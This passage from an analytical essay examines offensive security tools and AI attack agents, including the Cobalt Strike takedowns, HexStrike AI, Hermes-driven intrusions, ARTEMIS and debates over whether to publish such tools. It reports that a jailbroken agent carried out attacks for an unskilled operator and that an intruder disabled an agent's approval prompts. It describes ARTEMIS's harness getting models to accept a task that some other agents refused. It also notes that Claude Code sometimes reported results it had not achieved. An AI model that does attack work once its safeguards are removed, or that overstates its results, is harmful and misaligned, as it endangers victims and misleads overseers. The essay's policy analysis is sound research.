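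Meanwhile, the vetting kept out some defenders. When Microsoft's investigators tried to buy a copy to study, Fortra refused. "We don't just sell to anybody who wants it," Fortra's Bob Erdman later said. Vumetric's *Europol nukes nearly 600 IP addresses in Cobalt Strike crackdown* (2024) quotes a statement that criminals were exploiting cracked copies that security vendors could not defend against, and that Cobalt Strike should reconsider its policies. By then secrecy was mostly hindering people who obeyed the rules, though a seller can't easily make exceptions for everyone who claims to be a defender.

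### Going after the copies

Microsoft began its campaign in 2021. One of its engineers built a crawler that connected to every public Cobalt Strike server it could find, first on Microsoft's own cloud and then across the internet. It was harder to tell which servers belonged to criminals and which to hired testers. Fortra gives each kit it sells a licence number, called a watermark, which often survives in cracked copies, so Microsoft listed the watermarks that turned up in attacks on its customers. Fortra joined the campaign in early 2023 and contributed a list of more than 200 illegitimate watermarks linked to 3,500 servers.

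On 31 March 2023 a federal court in New York allowed Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group through which health organisations share information on threats, to disrupt the servers behind cracked copies of Cobalt Strike. The three had argued that criminals using these copies were breaching copyright and terms of service. In April they seized 153 US domains, so that infected machines contacted Microsoft instead of the criminals. They also sent notices about more than 1,900 addresses to the companies hosting them. Microsoft had been detecting nearly 1,000 cracked servers a day at the start, and by July that number had fallen by 25% worldwide and 50% in the United States. Some operators had moved to China and Russia, where American copyright notices are harder to enforce.

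Police forces then ran Operation Morpheus, led by Britain's National Crime Agency. From 24 to 28 June 2024, they and their partners flagged 690 addresses at 129 internet providers in 27 countries, and 593 of them (86%) were down by the end of the week. Some of these would probably have vanished that week without police action. Censys' *2025 State of the Internet Report* (2025), based on internet scans, puts the median life of a Cobalt Strike service at five days and the average at 11, though takedowns may be part of the reason those lives are so short.

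Watermarks have remained useful to investigators. Silent Push's *No Place to Hide* describes how two of them helped link a malware campaign to a ransomware affiliate with ties to the Black Basta, LockBit and Qilin gangs. Metasploit has no customer list, so investigators get no such clue from a free copy.

### Did abuse really fall by 80%?

In March 2025 Fortra announced that the number of unauthorised copies "observed in the wild" had fallen by 80% in two years. ITPro's *Cobalt Strike abusers have been dealt a hammer blow* adds that this refers to copies seen daily. The figure therefore measures how much unauthorised use is visible at one time and excludes unused copies on criminals' disks. Fortra did not publish the starting number or its method. If the starting number was Microsoft's figure of nearly 1,000 servers a day, about 200 would remain.

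Fortra sells Cobalt Strike and did the counting itself, so it matters whether others found the same result. Three security companies have published relevant figures. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on the break-ins the company investigates, while Bridewell's *2026 Cyber Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) and Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) count servers.

| Who counted | What they counted | Change |
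|---|---|---|
| Fortra | Unauthorised copies seen each day | Down 80% between 2023 and early 2025 |
| Mandiant | Share of investigations in which Beacon appeared | 24% in 2020, 28% in 2021, 15% in 2022, 10% in 2023, 5% in 2024, 2% in 2025 |
| Bridewell | Cobalt Strike servers | More than 6,000 in 2024, 3,944 in 2025 |
| Recorded Future | Cobalt Strike's share of attack-tool servers | About two-thirds in 2024, just over half in 2025 |

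Mandiant's series is the best check, because it records what intruders used on victims. Its figure fell by 80% between 2023 and 2025, which makes Fortra's claim believable. But the largest single drop, from 28% to 15%, came before the court order. The SANS Institute offers another explanation, that security products had concentrated on detecting Cobalt Strike until it became less effective for attackers. Mandiant's investigations also include North Korean workers hired under false identities, who have no need of Beacon, and more such cases would lower the percentage even if ransomware gangs used Beacon as often as before.

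The server counts show a smaller decline. Recorded Future saw only a slight fall in Cobalt Strike detections during 2025, and attributes the rest of the tool's lost share to having started tracking more tools. Bridewell's figures are uncertain because another page of the same report puts the 2025 total above 6,000. Neither company separates licensed servers from cracked ones, and both comparisons start in 2024, when much of the decline Fortra describes may already have happened. The counts do show that many servers remain. China hosted 42% of the servers Bridewell tracked in 2025, slightly less than the year before, so the campaign has done little to remove servers in places where notices are less effective. Recorded Future (2026) still listed Beacon among the tools most often seen after break-ins in the first half of this year.

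### Where the attackers went

If attackers just switched tools, the campaign caused them some inconvenience but protected few victims. Ransomware gangs can evidently operate without Beacon. They deployed or tried to deploy ransomware in 13% of the cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, while Beacon appeared in 2%.

What they use instead is less clear. The obvious candidate is Sliver, a free framework whose share of the servers Bridewell tracked rose from about 15% in 2024 to 23.2% in 2025. Most of that gain came from a fall in the total number of servers, from over 15,000 to 10,272. Bridewell concludes that attackers are using Sliver more, but the number of Sliver servers rose only from roughly 2,250 to 2,381. Brute Ratel, a commercial rival, fell from about 600 servers to 315. Havoc, another free framework, had 4.7% of the total. In Recorded Future's ranking, Sliver lost fifth place to RedGuard.

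Much of the switching may have happened earlier, since Recorded Future (2025) reported that detections of Sliver and Brute Ratel rose significantly during 2024. New tools also keep arriving. From October to December 2025, Bridewell saw more servers each month for AdaptixC2, the newer free framework that Russian gangs adopted, than for either Havoc or Brute Ratel. Some intruders add tools without giving up Cobalt Strike. The DFIR Report's *From a Single Click* (2025) reconstructs a break-in lasting nearly two months in which the intruder used both Brute Ratel and Cobalt Strike. The data suggest that attackers have spread across many frameworks, with no single successor.

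Vetting also failed to keep Brute Ratel out of criminals' hands, although its developer, Chetan Nayak, checked customers and could revoke licences. SC Media's *Novel threat simulation tool increasingly exploited by hackers* reports that former Conti members set up fake American companies to pass the check, and that Nayak blamed another campaign on a licence leaked by an aggrieved employee. Someone then cracked version 1.2.2, and revoking licences no longer stopped people who used that copy. Sophos' *The Phantom Menace* found a recent version for sale on criminal markets at $4,000, only $1,000 more than Nayak charged.

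### Outflank's private toolkit

Outflank, a small Dutch red-team company, used to publish many of its tools but kept the most powerful ones for its own staff. It later decided to sell those to selected red teams as Outflank Security Tooling. Outflank explained that it had found its public research and tools in reports of break-ins by criminals and state groups. It promised to choose customers it could trust, comply with export controls and take technical measures against leaks. It also said it would keep publishing less dangerous code and giving conference talks so that others could still learn from its work.

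This policy is more selective than what either side usually proposed in the dispute over offensive security tools, and it addresses the complaint that restriction stops newcomers from learning. It also suits Outflank's business. The company wrote that public tools were becoming easier for defenders to detect, and that its research had become too expensive to fund from its own engagements. A toolkit that few people have seen stays undetected for longer, so it is worth more to buyers. But secrecy also keeps the tools from companies that write detection rules.

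Outflank made these promises when it launched the product, so they are not evidence that its controls have worked. With fewer customers, there should be fewer places for a leak to start. The toolkit is now sold with Cobalt Strike under the same vetting, and it shares Cobalt Strike's basic weakness if a customer's copy leaks.

### Selling a copy and renting access

Fortra's most important decision is whether to sell to a customer, and it has to decide before it knows how the customer will behave. After the download, the software runs on the customer's machines and Beacon reports to the customer's server. Fortra can look for watermarks and ask hosting companies to act only after somebody has found a suspicious server. Even if the server is taken down, the intruder still has a copy of the software.

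Conti's front company might well have passed the identity checks for an AI company's vetted-access programme, since it was a real business. But the provider of a hosted model could then have monitored the account and closed it, and Conti would have had no copy of the software to crack. This advantage depends on the provider recognising an intrusion when the requests look like a tester's, and on nobody stealing the model's weights. A user who loses the account can also keep anything the model has already produced, such as an exploit, because it is an ordinary file.

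## HexStrike AI and other attack agents released as open source

An open-source attack agent is a published program that plans and runs attacks once the user connects it to a language model. If the model's provider closes the user's account, the user still has the program and can connect it to another model.

### The parts of an attack agent

Suppose the hospital's tester tells an agent to check whether the old web server is safe. The harness sends the model this instruction and a list of available tools. The model selects a scan, the harness runs it and returns the result, and the model selects the next tool. This continues until an exploit works or the model generates nothing new to try. The harness also keeps notes on what the agent has tried, and may pause for a person's approval before running a risky command. The scanners and exploits are mostly older programs that people used to run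 by hand.

HexStrike AI, released in 2025, is a harness of this kind. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Hexstrike-AI Tool to Accelerate Exploitation* quotes the security company Check Point as saying that the software turns a vague command into precise steps suited to the target, then carries them out with more than 150 security tools. Check Point also called these tools "150 specialised AI agents", which makes the release sound more unusual than it was. SC Media counts just over a dozen specialised agents, for jobs such as developing exploits. The release added the connection between models and tools.

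Villager has a similar design. It combines the tools of Kali Linux, a free operating system for penetration testers, with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A Chinese group called Cyberspike put it on PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers install software, before Dan Regalado and Amanda Rousseau of the security company Straiker described it in *Cyberspike Villager* in September 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Villager Pen Testing Tool Hits 11,000 PyPI Downloads* reports nearly 11,000 downloads in two months. That figure doesn't distinguish criminals from testers or curious researchers.

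Regalado and Rousseau feared that Villager, like Cobalt Strike, would spread from red teams to criminals. Metasploit is the closer precedent, because anyone could install Villager without being asked who they were, while criminals had to crack Cobalt Strike or deceive its seller to get it.

Some releases that attackers use contain less than this. Hermes, from the AI company Nous Research, is a general-purpose agent that runs continuously and retains information from earlier sessions. An attacker has to add the hacking tools and instructions. Another release, wooyun-legacy, consists mainly of knowledge. It is an add-on for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, that condenses more than 85,000 vulnerability reports collected by a Chinese bug-bounty site between 2010 and 2016. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that attackers have experimented with it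 to make a model analyze code more like an experienced vulnerability researcher.

### From forum posts to "real-world breaches"

In early September 2025, Check Point Research's *Check Point unpacks Hexstrike-AI, where AI orchestration meets real-world Zero-Day exploits* (2025) reported that within hours of HexStrike AI's release, people on dark web forums were discussing using it against three flaws in Citrix NetScaler, a product that companies use to manage traffic to their networks. The flaws had become public the week before, and at least one had been a zero-day. Forum users claimed that the tool cut the time needed to exploit the flaws from days to under ten minutes.

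The evidence that HexStrike AI worked in real attacks was weaker than the headlines suggested. iTnews' *Agentic cyber security AI abused for Citrix Netscaler attacks* reports that Check Point's Amit Weigman posted screenshots of forum posts by alleged attackers. Such posts are good evidence that people wanted to use the tool but weak evidence that it worked, because criminals boast, and some sell access or tools and have a reason to exaggerate. To confirm the claim, an investigator would need a victim's logs or a controlled test of the same exploit with and without HexStrike AI.

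The claim became stronger as others repeated it. Check Point's longer article attributed the ten-minute figure to the attackers, but Check Point Research's weekly summary described HexStrike AI as reducing exploitation time, without that attribution. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, keeps a database of AI incidents. An AI-generated entry there, *HexStrike AI Weaponized for Rapid Zero-Day Exploits Against Citrix Systems* (2025), stated that attackers' use of the tool had "directly led" to unauthorised access and had resulted in real breaches. A reader who found only that entry would conclude that HexStrike AI had caused a break-in, though the forum posts can't establish that one occurred.

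Better evidence of use came in May 2026, when Google Threat Intelligence Group analysed a suspected China-linked attacker who had deployed HexStrike AI and Strix, another penetration-testing framework, against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The attacker combined HexStrike AI with a separate memory system that kept a map of the target, so that the agent could choose its next reconnaissance tool by itself, and used Strix to look for flaws and check whether they were real. Google's account confirms that a serious attacker found HexStrike AI useful, but it describes reconnaissance and testing with no successful break-in, so it doesn't show how much damage the tool made possible.

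### Attacks that investigators could reconstruct

The first large case became public in November 2025, when Anthropic reported that a group it judged to be Chinese state-sponsored had used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations. A few of the attempts succeeded. The group had built its own attack framework around Claude Code and relied mostly on ordinary open-source testing tools. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, though the model's reports sometimes included results it had not achieved. The model itself was not open source, so Anthropic could close the group's accounts once it recognised the attack.

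In July 2026 an intruder using Hermes, an openly available AI agent, against Thailand's Ministry of Finance left three directories of files exposed on a server in Hong Kong. The security company Hunt.io and the researcher Bob Diachenko analyzed the 585 files in *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (2026). The intruder had switched off Hermes's approval prompts. Logs show that the agent then ran a public script to look for ways to gain administrator rights on a ministry machine. It also searched a web directory that belonged to the permanent secretary's office and held personnel records going back to 2012.

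Hunt.io says Hermes largely drove the attack. The logs support this account of the exploration inside the network, but nobody has established how the intruder first got in. The server also held password-testing scripts, custom malware and a Metasploit module for a flaw from 2017, all of which a person could have run by hand. Hunt.io found no evidence that files had left the network. Thailand's computer emergency team acknowledged receiving the report. The ministry did not publicly acknowledge the incident, according to The Record's *Hackers used autonomous AI agent to spy on Thailand's finance ministry*.

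Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a campaign with a different division of labour. A Chinese-speaking attacker ran a DeepSeek model through Hermes and gave it orders over the messaging app Telegram. The agent searched for vulnerable machines, fetched public exploits and launched attacks without further help. Security Affairs' *AI Runs the Hack* quotes Unit 42's estimate that the agent did hundreds of hours of target selection in minutes. Its own attacks were less successful, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that one against Langflow, a program for building AI applications, failed. Unit 42 confirmed that the campaign stole data from three Citrix NetScaler targets and ran commands on 11 notebook servers, and it attributed this confirmed impact to manual exploitation.

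This agent did the search, which reduced c, the work on each target in the attacker-cost inequality, but a skilled person still did the break-ins. That helps someone who already knows how to attack, but it does not show that a beginner could now carry out the same attacks.

A November 2026 case comes closer to showing that. ThreatRoundup's *A Jailbroken AI Agent Did the Hacking for an Attacker Who Couldn’t* (2026) summarises the security company SOCRadar's investigation of a French-speaking operator so unskilled that he could not find his own output files. In nine days he typed 1,801 plain-language orders to a Hermes agent that no longer refused harmful requests. The agent wrote the scanners, exploits and data-copying scripts, and the operator attacked more than 50 targets, mostly in Belgium, France and Switzerland. He stole an insurer's customer database and the archives of 13 town halls.

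The operator was actively involved, giving about 200 orders a day, or up to 36 for each target. The insurer had left a dashboard unpatched against a 2023 flaw, and Metasploit reportedly had an exploit for it. A modestly skilled attacker could have used that exploit without an agent, but this operator apparently could not. The case is therefore the best evidence here that an openly available agent can replace skill as well as time.

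These cases are probably not typical. Investigators could reconstruct the Thai and European operations because both operators had left their own servers open to the internet, and more careful attackers leave fewer logs. Counting copies of the agent doesn't show how often it is used for attacks, since Hermes is also popular for ordinary work. Hunt.io's search for exposed Hermes control panels returned 5,900 events in a month, but most of them may have had nothing to do with hacking.

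### How much of the capability is in the harness?

None of the attackers ran the same operation both with and without the harness, so that comparison has to come from experiments.

For *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), Riegler, Schwall and colleagues wrote a C program of about 550 lines and planted nine different flaws in it. To mislead simple scanners, they also added safe code that looked dangerous. Their pipeline used a model with 1.2 billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary laptop. Copies of the model with different roles searched the source code, helped by hand-written patterns that match suspicious text. The pipeline then fuzzed the program, feeding it many odd inputs to see what broke. Most of the inputs came from a hand-made collection, and a separate tool checked for memory errors. The full pipeline found all nine flaws in about four minutes.

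The researchers then removed the hand-written patterns, the hand-made inputs and a step that corrected the labels on findings, so the model had to find the flaws itself. It pointed to the right line of code for 2 of the 9 flaws and labelled only one of those correctly. None of the inputs it wrote crashed the program, so by that stricter test it found 0 of 9. Some of its inputs contained placeholder text or incomplete commands.

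Their breakdown of the successful run shows where the nine came from:

| Part of the full pipeline | Flaws found | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 7 | Stack overflow, heap overflow, format string, use-after-free, double free, null pointer, command injection |
| Searches of the source code | 4 | Stack overflow, command injection, integer overflow, built-in password |
| The model's own reading of the code | 1 | Built-in password |

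Some flaws appear twice, and a search also found the one flaw that the model found by reading. Conventional testing found nearly all of the flaws. The pipeline would quite possibly have scored almost as well without the model, and running it that way would settle that.

The score of 9 out of 9 deserves little weight by itself, as Riegler and colleagues say. They tuned five versions of the pipeline on the same nine flaws, and an early version appeared to find everything because it was reading the answers from comments in the source code. They base their argument on the gap between the two set-ups, which does show that a complete system's results can include work done by other software and not the model. But they did not vary the size of the model, so the experiment can't show whether a stronger one would need the hand-built parts.

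*Synthesizing Multi-Agent Harnesses for Vulnerability Discovery* (Liu et al., 2026) introduces AgentFlow, a system that automatically designs harnesses and tests them around much stronger models. AgentFlow represents a harness as a diagram of agents and the connections between them. A change to the diagram can add an agent, rewrite an agent's instructions, give it another tool, or alter how agents exchange information and retry failed work. AgentFlow first rejects changes that could not run, such as one that leaves an agent waiting for information that is never sent. It tests the rest and uses signals from the target program, such as crash reports and which parts of the code the agents reached, to decide what to change next.

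Riegler and colleagues report that a single model's success rate on a public test of 89 computer tasks ranged from about 20% to 80% depending on the harness. AgentFlow's harness reached 84.3% with Claude Opus 4.6. These results show how much a harness can matter when the model is already capable, though the test isn't mainly about hacking.

Liu and colleagues then ran AgentFlow on Google's Chrome browser, using the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. It found ten previously unknown flaws, all of which Google confirmed. Two were critical because they let an attacker escape the sandbox, the barrier that keeps a malicious web page away from the rest of the computer. Chrome is one of the most heavily tested programs in the world, so finding new flaws in it is far more impressive than finding planted ones in 550 lines of code.

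The Chrome run was also expensive. It used a cluster of 192 GPUs (the processors that run AI models) for seven days, or about 32,000 GPU-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to roughly $65,000, or $6,500 per flaw. A government or a gang like Conti could afford this, but the operator who lost his own files probably could not. Separating the harness's contribution from that of the computing power would require giving the same model the same cluster with an ordinary harness.

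Two other studies suggest which jobs need a specialised harness. *ChainAgent* (2026) looks for flaws in PHP web applications and works out how an attacker could combine them. With the same DeepSeek model, the ChainAgent harness found 136 real flaws, while OpenAI's general coding agent, Codex, found 58. The gap was much wider for working out the combinations, and giving Codex the stronger GPT-5.4 model did not close it. ChainAgent's developers ran this comparison themselves and had an incentive to tune their own system more carefully than Codex.

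*Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (2026) found a smaller advantage for specialised agents on commercial programs whose source code is not available. General agents were nearly as good at finding flaws but struggled to prove them with a working demonstration. They became competitive at that too after the researchers connected them to purpose-built tools for exploring and debugging such programs. Those tools comprise 8,700 lines of code, less than half the length of the researchers' main agent. The team also found 39 zero-days in Windows components and reported them privately to Microsoft.

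Together, the experiments suggest that a general agent with a good model can already do much of the search for flaws. Specialised software seems to add more when the agent has to prove that a flaw is real or combine several into an attack.

### What this means for someone publishing a harness

Riegler and colleagues conclude that limits on access to a model, such as those on Claude Mythos Preview, are necessary but not sufficient, because they do not cover whoever builds the harness. That person knows what the tools add and can test the complete system, but European law does not clearly make them responsible for testing it. The European Commission's guidance treats someone who modifies a general-purpose model as its provider only if the change takes more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original, and building a harness involves no training.

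They propose that evaluators and companies that report or rely on capability figures carry out the assessment, and they don't expect attackers to comply. The author of a harness could run a similar test before releasing it, comparing it with a free general agent on the same model and then repeating the comparison with the best open-weight model available. Publication gives attackers little if the two harnesses perform alike, but if the new one finds twice as many flaws or turns them into working attacks far more often, the author has an added risk to consider. As with cochise, the result would need updating when better models appear.

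Riegler and colleagues decided to publish their framework openly. They considered vetting people who requested it, but thought the added danger was low and that checks would mainly burden poorly funded defenders and regulators. That seems right for a pipeline tuned to nine planted flaws. Their argument that anyone could rebuild the system from the paper is less persuasive. Defenders would lose little from a restriction if rebuilding were easy, and if it takes skill and months of work, publishing the code saves attackers that work too. Liu and colleagues' early release avoided part of this problem because it described AgentFlow's method without including an official copy of the code, according to a personal blog in late April 2026 (gianfree-notes, 2026).

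The usual objection to such caution is that skilled attackers can build their own harnesses. Riegler and colleagues raise it themselves, arguing that the states and organised criminals who most worry policymakers already have the expertise. The group that Anthropic caught supports their argument. An attack on Taiwan's government may also support it. Tom's Hardware reports that an Israeli security firm traced the attack to a tool built from open-source parts.

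But the suspected China-linked attacker in Google's report used HexStrike AI and Strix, much as Turla used Metasploit, so even capable groups sometimes prefer a public tool. People who can't build a harness may attack only if a public one is available. Riegler and colleagues concede that expertise is a barrier for the typical attacker, and that a harness becomes a commodity once somebody publishes it. The second point weakens the case for publication, because publishing a harness removes the barrier.

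A better argument for publishing is that attackers have substitutes. The European operator used Hermes, which Nous Research released for general work, and withholding HexStrike AI would not have stopped him. Developers of attack harnesses can fairly make this argument about the parts that any general agent already provides, such as planning, memory and the ability to run a scanner. The argument is weaker for software that proves flaws are real or chains them together. Withholding only that software would be the obvious compromise, but it is the software the hospital's tester needs most.

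## What researchers publish and what they hold back

University researchers have built many of the attack agents that anyone can download. Their careers depend on publishing, and reviewers want enough detail to check a result, but the same detail helps strangers run the agent. A team can publish its results alone, include the prompts (its written instructions to the model), or release the whole harness.

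### GPT-4 and fifteen known flaws

Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) withheld the prompt they used in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*. They collected 15 n-day flaws in open-source software, reproduced them in an isolated test environment, and gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a web browser, a search engine, a terminal and tools for writing and running code.

When given the public description of each flaw, the agent exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) in at least one of five tries, though only 40% of all tries succeeded. Without the descriptions, it exploited one (7%) but identified the right flaw in five cases, so finding the flaw was not its only difficulty. Nine other models exploited none of the flaws, even with the descriptions. A successful exploit cost about $8.80 in model use, compared with an estimated $25 for half an hour of an expert's time.

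Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, disputed the conclusions and noted that the set was mostly web flaws. Eleven of the 15 flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised them. But the agent could search the web, so the experiment doesn't show how much it worked out from the description and how much it took from exploits others had posted.

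Fang and colleagues wrote that they withheld the prompt "for ethical reasons". They added in their ethics statement that OpenAI, which saw the findings before publication, had explicitly asked them not to release it. These reasons are compatible, but OpenAI also had a commercial reason to keep instructions for hacking with its product private. In the same statement, Fang and colleagues offered to supply the prompt on request, but they did not say who would qualify to receive it.

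It is hard to tell how much the withholding achieved. The agent was only 91 lines of code built on a standard framework, and the paper described the prompt in general terms, so a competent programmer could have tried to write a substitute. Yet Fang and colleagues guessed that their prompt was the main reason their agent did much better than an agent that another team had tested. If they were right, withholding the prompt slowed attackers somewhat, but it also made it harder for other researchers to test the guess.

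That time has run out, because many teams have since published complete agents. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025) surveys papers that introduce attack agents. In its 2026 revision, 21 of the 54 papers came with public source code, and another six printed their offensive prompts.

### ARTEMIS on a live university network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested their agent, ARTEMIS, on the computer science network of a large research university, with about 8,000 machines in scope. Ten security professionals, paid $2,000 each, tested the same network for up to ten hours. Because people depended on these machines, a researcher watched every agent run and could stop it, and the university's IT staff monitored the network.

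In ARTEMIS, a supervising model keeps notes and a to-do list and assigns jobs to other agents. A separate component writes instructions suited to each job. When a scan turns up something interesting, the supervisor can send an agent to investigate immediately while other work continues. Before ARTEMIS submits a finding, a checking module tries to reproduce it. When the supervisor would otherwise stop, ARTEMIS summarises its progress and starts a new session. This let it run for 16 hours, whereas OpenAI's Codex stopped in under 20 minutes on the same task.

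Lin and colleagues gave points for the technical difficulty and severity of each valid finding, with a penalty if the participant had confirmed a flaw without exploiting it. To match the professionals' time, they counted only ARTEMIS's first ten hours. Some of the 15 ranked results were:

| Place | Participant | Valid submissions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best professional | 100% | 111.4 |
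| 2 | ARTEMIS with a mix of models | 82% | 95.2 |
| 3 | Second-best professional | 100% | 90.0 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 55% | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex with GPT-5 | 57% | 38.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent, an older research agent, with GPT-5 | 80% | 19.4 |

Lin and colleagues report both second place and a cost of $18 an hour in their abstract, but these results come from different versions of their system. The $18 version used GPT-5 and came seventh. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, about what an average American penetration tester earns. Both hourly costs cover only model use, not the people who watched the models.

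ARTEMIS made mistakes that a person would rarely make. It reported that it had logged in with default passwords when the server had sent it back to the login page. It also struggled with graphical screens. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take control of Windows machines through a remote-access device, while ARTEMIS reported minor configuration faults and moved on. But it broke into an old server that the professionals had given up on because their browsers refused to load its page. When Lin and colleagues later gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each at least once, so its main weakness was noticing flaws rather than exploiting them.

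The test was more realistic than a set of puzzles but easier than a real intrusion. The IT staff knew about it and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked, so the ranking doesn't show whether ARTEMIS could avoid being caught. The sample was also too small for statistical tests.

Anthropic's Claude Code and another agent, MAPTA, refused the task, but ARTEMIS met no refusals with the same underlying models. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to ARTEMIS's harness and prompts. Publishing ARTEMIS may therefore give users a way around some models' safeguards as well as a penetration-testing tool.

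### Four reasons for publishing ARTEMIS

Lin and colleagues released the code. They argued that attack agents serve defenders as well as attackers, and that the added risk is minimal because others have released similar tools and such tools are easy to build. They also argued that regulators need evidence and that other researchers should be able to reproduce the work.

Dual use alone doesn't settle whether to publish, since it is also the reason people worry about publication. Lin and colleagues make a better argument, which is that human testers are too expensive to employ continuously and many organisations can't get closed commercial agents. But defenders also have to filter out false findings and keep the agent from damaging live systems, while intruders don't much care about damage. A university with an IT department can do this work more easily than a hospital without one.

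The claim of minimal added risk is the most important, because almost any author can make it, and every author can be right even as the total risk grows. Take the attacker from the attacker-cost example, who expects to gain $1,000 from each target and has free tools, but spends $2,000 on the work. Suppose each newly published agent cuts the cost of that work by 10%. After six releases the work costs $1,063, so the attack still loses money. The seventh release lowers the cost to $957 and makes the attack profitable. Yet the seventh team saved the attacker only $106, about half of what the first team did, and could truthfully call its contribution small. Each team also compares its agent with everything already published, so every release makes the next one easier to justify.

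The total harm doesn't have to grow like this. If seven agents do the same job equally well, the first does all the harm and the other six add nothing. But Lin and colleagues' own results suggest that ARTEMIS did more than match existing agents. When all three ran on GPT-5, ARTEMIS scored 53.2 on the university network, well above both Codex and CyAgent. One trial of each is weak evidence, but a team can't easily claim both that its agent is a clear advance on the free ones and that publishing it adds almost nothing to them.

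To show the total, a team could report how much cheaper an attack has become since a fixed date, such as January 2024, as well as comparing its agent with the latest release. That figure would not settle whether the team should publish, because withholding one agent changes little if everyone else publishes. Limiting the total would require a rule that covers many teams.

The need for evidence is a stronger reason to publish a study than to publish its code. Regulators can learn from the rankings, costs and errors even if criminals cannot download the agent. Outside experts should be able to check the results, but the team could give them the code privately.

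Reproducibility is generally a good reason to publish code, but it applies only partly here because nobody can repeat the main experiment. It took place on a live network whose owner has since fixed the flaws, and Lin and colleagues list a runnable copy of that network as future work. With the code, other researchers can at least test ARTEMIS elsewhere and find out which parts of it help, which they could not easily do with Fang and colleagues' agent.

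OpenAI, which had asked for that earlier prompt to stay private, helped fund the ARTEMIS study. The gift was unrestricted, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI thought of the release.

### What 54 papers did about misuse

Happe and Cito examined whether researchers who build attack agents do anything about the risk of misuse. They found 35 papers through a database of published research and 19 preprints by following citations to two early papers. They scored each paper on eleven points, such as whether it discussed harms and whether its authors released the code. They drew these points from the Menlo Report, a US government guide to ethics in computing research, and from the 2026 rules of six security conferences. Happe scored all the papers, two AI models scored them again, and both researchers reviewed the disagreements.

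| What the paper reported | Number of papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Precautions to protect the experiment | 49 | 91% |
| Recognition that the agent could be misused | 31 | 57% |
| Public source code | 21 | 39% |
| Getting around a model's safeguards | 9 | 17% |
| A concrete measure against misuse | 8 | 15% |
| Code withheld or restricted for security reasons | 4 | 7% |
| A warning that better models would increase misuse | 2 | 4% |

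Eight papers included concrete measures, such as restricting access, reporting newly discovered flaws or giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. The total rises to 17 if general advice, such as hardening a system, also counts. None of the nine teams that got around a model's safeguards reported telling the model's provider. Happe and Cito trace this habit to the two early papers, one of them their own.

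The survey measures only what researchers wrote in their papers. Another 23 papers don't state whether the code was available, and some of those teams may have kept it private for safety. Happe and Cito also did a much more generous count, treating unexplained withholding as a countermeasure and lab precautions as recognition of the risk. By that count, researchers recognised the risk in 52 papers and acted on it in 38. The stricter count is also generous in one respect, because it credits papers for giving advice whether or not any defender can use it.

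In their paper on the ethics of attack agents, Happe and colleagues examine the defence that researchers aren't to blame for what strangers do with their code. They start from the philosopher Luciano Floridi's view that everyone who helps cause a harm is by default fully responsible for it, whatever they intended. But they think it would be problematic to blame a developer if a user later connected a stronger model that got past well-built safeguards in a way nobody could have foreseen.

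That seems fair when the danger was unforeseeable, but fewer and fewer cases will qualify. After the jump in cochise's success rate, a researcher should expect the next generation of models to make a published agent stronger, even without knowing exactly how. Happe and colleagues note that the common excuse that an agent is too weak for criminals to use has become less convincing.

They recommend that researchers put the attacking parts of their work behind controlled access and publish an analysis of how others might modify the harness. They also warn against relying on approval prompts, which protect honest users from accidents but don't stop a criminal from approving an attack.

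### What the conferences require

Conferences can hold many research teams to one rule because academics need their papers accepted. USENIX Security had the strictest ethics rules for 2026 among the six conferences that Happe and Cito compared. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) explains that every submission had to include an ethics analysis based on the people the research might affect. Authors also had to describe how they had reduced the harms or list those that remained. IEEE S&P required an ethics section too. The other four conferences asked for one only in some cases or not at all, though all six could reject a paper over its ethics.

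USENIX has since made the ethics appendix optional, though strongly encouraged, for the 2027 conference (*Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers*, 2026). Reviewers will still judge the ethics of each paper, and the organisers expect them to concentrate on work with new or substantial risks.

USENIX still requires an appendix on open science. Before the conference will accept a paper, its authors must publish any submitted code that can be made public. They may withhold code because of "adversarial risk", but they must explain why, and USENIX asks them to show it to the reviewers in confidence if they can. A team that withholds an attack agent must justify that in writing, while a team that publishes one needn't unless a reviewer asks. This is sensible for most security research, where open code helps others check the work. It seems backwards for attack agents, and USENIX could fix it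 by requiring a short explanation for either choice.

Even a mandatory ethics section might change little. Happe and Cito predict that teams could meet most of the 2026 rules by describing possible harms without preventing any. They want conferences to ask directly about the conditions of release and the help offered to defenders. But conferences cannot recall code that is already online, and USENIX lets authors post their papers publicly during review.

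### Releasing only defensive agents

In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) propose a way to build attack agents without giving them to everyone. They argue that criminals will get such agents anyway, because safeguards fail once an attacker controls the model, so defenders should build strong ones first and use them to find out how attacks will happen.

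Under their plan, developers would save numbered versions of an attack agent as it improves, test each one and assign it to a tier that determines where it may operate. The agent would run only in a cyber range, a copy of real systems cut off from the internet, where tamper-evident logs would record everything it does. Researchers would turn its successful attacks into suggested patches, tests and training material for defensive agents. They would release only these defensive agents, which would detect attacks, trace flaws to their causes and repair them.

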